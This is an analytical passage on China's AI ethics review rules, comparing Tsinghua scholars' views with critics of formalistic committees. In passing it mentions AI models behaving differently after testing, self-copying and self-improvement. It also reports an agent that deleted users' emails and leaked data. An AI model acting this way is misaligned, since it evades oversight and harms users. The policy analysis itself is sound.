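The review rules put much more weight on research and development than this framework does. Once a company offers a service to the public, other regulators take over much of the work. Xue and Pang's approach would therefore need ethics committees to cooperate well with the officials who supervise products and share what they learned during the research.

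### Xue on keeping up and keeping control

By July 2026, Xue was more worried about the speed of AI. In a People's Daily interview, translated in Pekingnology's *Let's Talk It Through* (2026), he said that governance tends to lag behind the technology because governments must make laws carefully. He also praised China for introducing rules quickly when problems emerge and called it the most proactive country in guiding AI. Both claims could be true, since China could act faster than other countries and still be too slow for the technology.

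In a speech published the same month in *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, Xue (2026) compared today's AI models to the engines of early cars. Cars changed society only after governments and companies had built roads and petrol stations and introduced insurance, driving licences and traffic laws. He said AI similarly needs rules on liability, auditing and certification, as well as regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision.

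Xue wants values such as fairness and transparency to become "measurable and enforceable technical requirements". The 2026 AI Measures fall short of this because they set no numerical standards. Measurement would still require judgement, because a system generally can't satisfy all the common measures of fairness at once and someone has to choose between them. Xue's list of China's main policies in the speech included the Cybersecurity Law, the rules on deep synthesis and generative AI, and ethical and security standards, but not the 2026 AI Measures, which were then about four months old.

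Xue's position on human control is stricter than the review rules. He told the People's Daily that people must never delegate value judgements to AI and must keep ultimate control of AI systems. This would seem to rule out the system described in the previous section, which ranks emergency patients without a nurse's approval, because deciding who waits longest is at least partly a value judgement. Under the rules, an ethics committee and an expert panel could approve that system.

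Xue considers loss of control the most worrying type of AI risk. He said the world must avoid a stage at which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers. The reconsideration list has no entry for research in which AI improves itself. A laboratory could argue that the entry on highly autonomous systems doesn't apply, because an AI system that does research while running on the laboratory's own computers isn't in a setting with safety or health risks.

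### Liang Zheng on tolerance and red lines

Liang made his only known comment on the 2026 AI Measures in April 2026. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) reports that he called for balancing development and security, with oversight graded by risk and "tolerance for prudent innovation". He also wanted a regulatory environment that allows for failure, so that AI can become a pillar industry.

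The wording probably comes from *baorong shenshen* (包容审慎), a standard Chinese policy phrase for tolerant and prudent regulation. If so, Liang was asking both regulators and innovators to be prudent. It is also unclear whether he meant failures that are a normal part of innovation, such as a product that doesn't sell, or failures that ethics review is supposed to prevent, such as a medical system that harms patients.

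The 2026 AI Measures already grade oversight to some extent through expert reconsideration. Liang's comment supports grading in general, but there is no sign that he endorsed the exemption for projects that go through algorithm filing.

His other statements are about AI regulation generally, but they help explain his position. He told CGTN in March 2024 that some companies complained that norms would slow them down, but that developing AI without a red line would be riskier for the industry. He compared controlling a powerful AI to controlling a monkey, which people can't reason with and have to put in a zoo. In the China Daily article *China shaping AI governance mechanism*, Liang (2025) described China's approach as a combination of law, technical standards and ethical guidelines, and added that China regards a failure to develop as the greatest insecurity. This view gives regulators a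 reason to count delay as a risk too, but it could also become an excuse to approve almost anything.

Liang explained agile governance in most detail in a July People's Daily interview, Wang Meihua's *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？* (2026). His slogan is "small steps, quickly". He said regulators should first check whether existing rules can deal with a new problem. If they can, officials should issue guidance on how to apply them, and courts can publish judicial interpretations without waiting for a new law. Regulators can write formal rules once they understand the problem and people broadly agree on what to do. Liang cited China's rules on facial recognition as an example.

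The Institute for AI International Governance's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics and Governance* (2026) describes agile governance in similar terms, as flexible institutions, coordination between many groups and different layers of regulation for different settings. As well as speed, this means that government isn't the only body making decisions.

Liang doesn't want this approach for every risk. He separates dangers within the technology, such as loss of control, from harmful or mistaken uses and from wider social effects such as unemployment. For dangers within the technology, he recommends research into explainable AI and firm red lines. His model for the red lines is gene editing that affects future generations, which he thinks society should prohibit until scientists understand the consequences. For harmful uses, he thinks existing law can handle many cases and new rules, such as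 labeling requirements for AI-generated content, can fill the gaps.

This is the clearest answer any of the three scholars gives to the conflict between prevention and agility. Regulators can move in small steps when they can correct a mistake, but they need a prohibition when they might not get a second chance. It is hard to tell in time which situation they are in. Liang said that some models had already shown signs in 2026 of finding vulnerabilities, carrying out attacks and improving themselves, and that there were no effective ways to deal with this. He didn't say where the red line should be.

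Liang was more specific about responsibility. Early in 2026, an AI agent nicknamed "the lobster" became popular in China, and some users found that it had deleted important emails or leaked information. Liang said users are responsible for the permissions they give an agent, but developers and providers must also bear product liability. For self-driving cars and surgical robots, he wants developers to divide responsibility according to the system's level of autonomy and its setting, and to build that division into the design. Liang was not discussing ethics review, but an ethics committee could ask for this division of responsibility in a project's application.

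### Where their emphasis differs

All three think ethics governance should serve innovation, and none wants to rely on voluntary principles alone. They would probably look for different things in the same project. Suppose a small company wants to develop an AI agent that can read a customer's emails and make payments. Li would care whether a competent committee with members from several disciplines reviewed the work before it began. Xue would focus more on what happened after approval, including whether anyone could measure the agent's reliability and whether customers kept control of their money. Liang would want the scrutiny to match the possible harm, with a lighter process for drafting emails than for moving large sums.

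These priorities can conflict. A full committee might be too expensive for the company, and frequent changes to the norms could leave its engineers unsure what to build. The new service centres could help with the cost but would do less about the uncertainty, because they would have to work with the same changing norms.

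## Where the scholars and the critics differ

The Tsinghua scholars mostly accept the design of ethics review and want to make it more agile, measurable or tolerant. Several researchers elsewhere in China have a more basic worry that many committees barely review anything. The two groups seldom reply to each other, so a reader has to piece the disagreement together from separate publications.

### Does review bind?

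Zhao Jingwu, a legal scholar at Beihang University, argues in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* (2025) that ethics review in China is often a formality. Zhao thinks the scope, standards and procedure of AI reviews are vague because nobody has settled what review is for. The process resembles risk regulation, but committees apply social norms that aren't legally binding. Zhao therefore sees their decisions as judgements about whether a project is reasonable, and doubts that such "soft" governance can control the risks of AI.

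Zhao proposes first separating the general ethics committee from the ethics review committee. The Chinese text of the 2023 Measures treats them as one body by putting the word "review" in brackets in the committee's name. Zhao would make a review committee compulsory only for organisations working in sensitive fields. Authorities would use its findings alongside safety risk assessments when deciding how to handle a project. Zhao would apply review to new ways of using AI, work with significant and unusual ethical risks, and work by technology companies that act as gatekeepers.

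The first half of this is close to existing law, since the duty to set up a committee already depends on whether the research is "sensitive". The three situations are more informative than that word, which is undefined, although "significant and unusual" needs a definition too. Linking the findings to safety assessments would change more, because an unfavourable ethics review would then have consequences outside the organisation. But a company's committee might find fewer problems if it knew a regulator would act on them.

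The legal texts offer good support for Li Zhengfeng's view that ethical norms are no longer entirely soft. Huang (2024) notes in *The History and Functions of Science and Technology Ethics Committees* that the December 2021 revision of the Science and Technology Progress Law called for a national ethics committee and a sound review mechanism. Under Article 47 of the 2023 Measures, starting work without approval can lead to civil liability for damage, and to criminal liability if the conduct is a crime.

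Local governments can also base review requirements on voluntary norms. In December 2024 the Chongqing science bureau issued *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), a guideline for ethics reviews in the city. It cites the 2021 Ethical Norms for AI, which Xue Lan's committee issued as advice, and adds AI management, development, supply and use to the kinds of work that need a review.

Li is right that law can make a team obtain approval, but much of Zhao's complaint is about getting committees to think carefully, and law is less effective at that. A committee that approves everything after a short, polite meeting could probably avoid the penalties for favouritism and neglect of duty.

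The penalties for AI have a similar weakness. Article 32 of the 2026 AI Measures requires violations to be handled under the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. A company that leaks personal data can already be punished under the data laws, whether or not it held an ethics review.

There is some evidence that ethics reviews can be a formality. Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024), in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, report that tight deadlines for funding applications led committees to stamp paperwork without a substantive review, and that some projects still didn't get one after they were funded. The paper came out about five months after the 2023 Measures took effect, so it mostly describes practices that began before them.

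The criticism also comes from inside the system, from the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a research institute under the industry ministry. Its slides *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025) list "formalistic" ethics review as one cause of the risk of losing control of AI. More than ten Chinese AI companies, including Huawei and Tencent, had also told CCID what they wanted from regulators: supervision that distinguishes between uses and levels of risk, better coordination between rules, and clearer definitions of terms such as the capacity to mobilise society. The reconsideration list uses almost the same term and doesn't define it.

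Officials have accepted part of the criticism about standards. Yao (2026) reports in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* that the 2026 AI Measures respond to incomplete standards, inadequate technical means and a shortage of governance tools in AI companies. A committee with no good way to test a model will find it hard to do more than check paperwork.

Huang, a philosopher at Fudan University, offers the best defence of a fairly procedural system. Huang argues that a committee should reach a judgement that people with different values can accept, that this rarely requires a highly theoretical debate, and that fair procedure has ethical value of its own. Huang would also screen out illegal projects first, so that committees could spend their time on hard cases. This is sensible, but the 2023 Measures give committees much of the legal checking too. Huang's defence also works only if committee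 members actually deliberate.

Ma Jie, of Suzhou University of Science and Technology, wants more deliberation. In *科技伦理审查的适应性机制研究*, Ma (2026) criticises reviews that work through a checklist only once. For example, data from which a company has removed people's names may be anonymous on the day of the review, but someone could later identify those people by combining it with another dataset. Ma proposes a method based on the philosopher John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which reviewers keep adjusting their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. Evidence from a technology's use would start a new round.

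China's rules require committees to follow up on approved projects, but Zhou and colleagues say that organisations care more about speed than quality and more about the first review than later ones. Ma's method would address this but take much more time than many committees now spend. Zhao's narrower system seems easier to run with the people available.

### Can an organisation review its own work?

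The international model for ethics review has included some independence from the start. Huang traces it to the 1975 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement on research with human subjects, under which researchers were to send their plans to a "specially appointed independent committee". The Chinese rules also call for independence, but place the committee inside the organisation whose projects it reviews.

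The 2023 Measures require committee members to withdraw from cases where they have a conflict of interest, and bar outside advisers from having a direct interest in the project. They also let anyone report a violation to the organisation or to the authorities. But the organisation pays for the committee and supplies its staff and office. The Measures don't give anyone else the job of choosing the committee's members, so a member who often blocks profitable projects may not be invited back.

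The voting rule limits outside members' power to block decisions. A decision needs four votes at a meeting of either five or six people, so two outsiders can block it when five attend but not when six do. Requiring three outsiders at every meeting of up to eight people would ensure that they could block a decision, though small companies might struggle to find three.

Another problem is that the Measures allow a minority of a large committee to approve a project. Zhou and colleagues compare the Measures with the separate 2023 rules for medical research, which require the support of more than half of all committee members. A 15-member medical committee therefore needs eight votes to approve a project. Under the Measures, a committee of the same size could approve one with four votes at a meeting of five. Zhou and colleagues welcome the change because it suits small organisations and those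 with new committees. It does the least harm there, but it also applies to large organisations.

Expert reconsideration is the strongest answer to the criticism that organisations review their own research. Zhou and colleagues describe it as part of a move away from giving the organisation the final say. They report that Sichuan was building a pool of experts with a senior professional title or a doctorate, preferring those trained or experienced in ethics review. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu had begun similar work.

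However, an independent panel can review a project only if the organisation running it reports it. The same authors call reliance on such reports unrealistic, since researchers may avoid review on purpose or by accident and organisations may report late or not at all. They also expect standards to vary between panels, and they want stricter rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest instead of relying on experts' self-discipline.

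In 2024 many AI organisations were not yet reviewing the ethics of their own work. Zhou and colleagues write that most research institutes and companies working on AI and other emerging technologies had no ethics committee, and that some knew they were required to have one and avoided it. They give no count, so this is their assessment, not a survey result. For small institutes, they recommend regional committees, which could also connect the first review to expert reconsideration.

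The 2026 service centres partly follow this idea. The 2026 AI Measures put them under government supervision and require them to have full-time staff who can review AI. A centre should be more independent than a committee of the applicant's colleagues. But the Measures don't specify who pays for its reviews, and a centre that depends on fees might not want a reputation for refusing projects.

Making ethics committees independent wouldn't solve their shortage of expertise. Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, said in Zhang Fan's *AI与伦理* (2026) that the ability of ethics committees still varies widely between institutions. Liu was talking about medicine, where Chinese committees have decades of experience. AI companies that set up their first committee this year will probably find competent review harder. Li Zhengfeng's call for committees from several disciplines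 would help with expertise, but it wouldn't by itself make them independent, because the members could still all work for the same employer.

### Do the triggers fit the risks?

The reconsideration list sorts AI systems by their uses and effects, not by general capability or computing power. One good reason for this is that a small model that controls a ventilator can be more dangerous than a large one that summarises novels. Another is that computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same hardware.

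This approach is poorly suited to Xue Lan's concern about loss of control. If a laboratory uses a very capable model only for its own research, danger could arise before anyone has decided what the product is for.

Even if such a model reached an expert panel through the entry on public opinion, the panel might focus on propaganda when it should ask whether the laboratory can stop the model. A threshold based on computing power would be crude, but the laboratory could at least check it before training began.

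CCID had identified the problem a year before the 2026 AI Measures. It defined loss-of-control risk as AI behaviour and effects that exceed what people expect, understand and can control, and warned that self-learning systems may become unpredictable. CCID also says it supported the industry ministry's work on AI ethics. Even so, the ministry left the three AI entries on the list unchanged.

The ordinary review under the 2026 AI Measures covers control, but its questions about robustness and user intervention suit a delivery robot better than a model that obeys every command during testing and behaves differently afterwards. The Measures don't tell committees to look for deception, self-copying or self-improvement, though a good committee could ask about them.

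On 19 May 2026, the National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee released further guidance, the Guidelines for Ethical Security of AI Applications. Barbara Li writes in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the guidelines list nine principles and six major risks, the first of which is the weakening of human oversight. They require human oversight of AI services in high-risk settings such as finance, healthcare and education, and ask developers to take precautions with AI agents and humanoid robots. These provisions are closer to what Xue wants than anything in the reconsideration list.

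Li, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, calls the guidelines the first to cover the whole life of an AI system. That seems too generous, since the 2021 Ethical Norms already covered development, supply and use. The guidelines' coverage of agents and humanoid robots is the more important addition. According to her summary, the strongest oversight duty still depends on the setting, so a laboratory that keeps its model for internal research might not be subject to it. The guidelines also add nothing to the reconsideration list.

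On 1 December 2026 Xinhua reported another set of ethics guidelines, for developing intelligent robots. Guidance for each kind of product can be more precise than a general rule, but a general-purpose model may be used in many products or in none. Chongqing's broader category would make it harder for a laboratory there to avoid an ordinary ethics review, but it wouldn't put the laboratory's project on the national list.

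The industry and science ministries can change that list without rewriting the Measures. Adding research on self-improving AI would be a fairly small step, and would fit both Xue's warnings and Liang Zheng's case for firm red lines. It would be harder to describe that research precisely enough that not every laboratory using AI to write code has to go before a panel.

### Evidence from practice

Three deadlines for annual reports have passed since the 2023 Measures took effect, so the government should have plenty of information about how review works. But the Measures don't require it to publish the number of registered committees, reconsidered projects or penalties. Without those totals, outsiders can't tell whether there are few violations or the system misses most of them.

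The 2026 pilot programme has more specific targets. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* gives the programme's dates as 1 June to 30 November. Provinces had until 20 May, 11 days after the ministry's notice, to nominate one or two cities and submit a plan. Provincial authorities had to conduct at least three expert reviews of high-risk work and use what they learned to help update the reconsideration list. The programme also aimed to produce more than five standards and a database of ethics cases.

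Three reviews are enough to test the forms and deadlines, but not to find out whether different panels reach consistent decisions. The incentives could also encourage cities to focus on formalities. The ministry checks progress every month, and cities that perform well can receive publicity, funding and favourable policies. Cities can easily count new committees and standards, but their success stories may never include the harmful projects that committees stopped.

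The ministry said on 26 August that it was organising reviews and services in several cities, according to the Beijing News's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026). The cities were due to submit summary reports after the pilot ended. Zeng Tieyong, an AI researcher at Beijing Normal-Hong Kong Baptist University, told Southern Finance in an interview republished by China Daily that the pilot moved Chinese governance from broad principles towards daily operation. The summary reports would be a good test of his claim, especially if they included refusals and disagreements.

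Companies have begun to respond. Soul App, a social platform that uses AI, set up an AI ethics and governance committee in June 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026). Ethics review is relevant to its business because Xinhua named emotional dependence as one of the risks behind the pilot. However, one new committee is little evidence of what the rest of the industry will do, and it might not delay a popular feature.

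Regulators do take action against AI companies, but the best-documented example involves rules other than the ethics rules. Barbara Li reports that Shanghai, Zhejiang and several other provinces launched a four-month campaign in 2026 against unsafe training data, misinformation, illegal content and harm to children. She doesn't list missing ethics reviews among the targets. This fits Zhao's view that ethics review needs to be connected to the rules that regulators already enforce.

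Wang Shuo, a doctoral student at Tsinghua, thinks the research field is partly responsible for the lack of evidence. Wang counted 7,103 papers on science and technology ethics and related subjects published in leading Chinese journals by 2024, about 60% of them from 2019 onwards. Most of this research is still theoretical, and Wang argues that it can't guide governance well without surveys, case studies, analysis of social media and experiments.

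Tsinghua has started on the surveys. Its researchers surveyed the public in 2023 and 5,000 university students in 2024, asking the students about their attitudes to ethics, knowledge of ethics policy and courses taken. Wang also describes an analysis of online reactions to the gene-edited babies, in which some people cared more about China getting ahead than about following international ethical standards, a view that was little evident in official condemnation of the experiment.

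These studies measure what people think about technology, but Wang's methods could also be used to study whether ethics committees work. Researchers could interview committee members about projects they refused, or send the same invented AI project to 20 committees and compare the decisions. Wide disagreement would give Zhao better evidence that the standards are too vague, while approval by all 20 of a project with an obvious and serious flaw would indicate a worse problem than vague standards.
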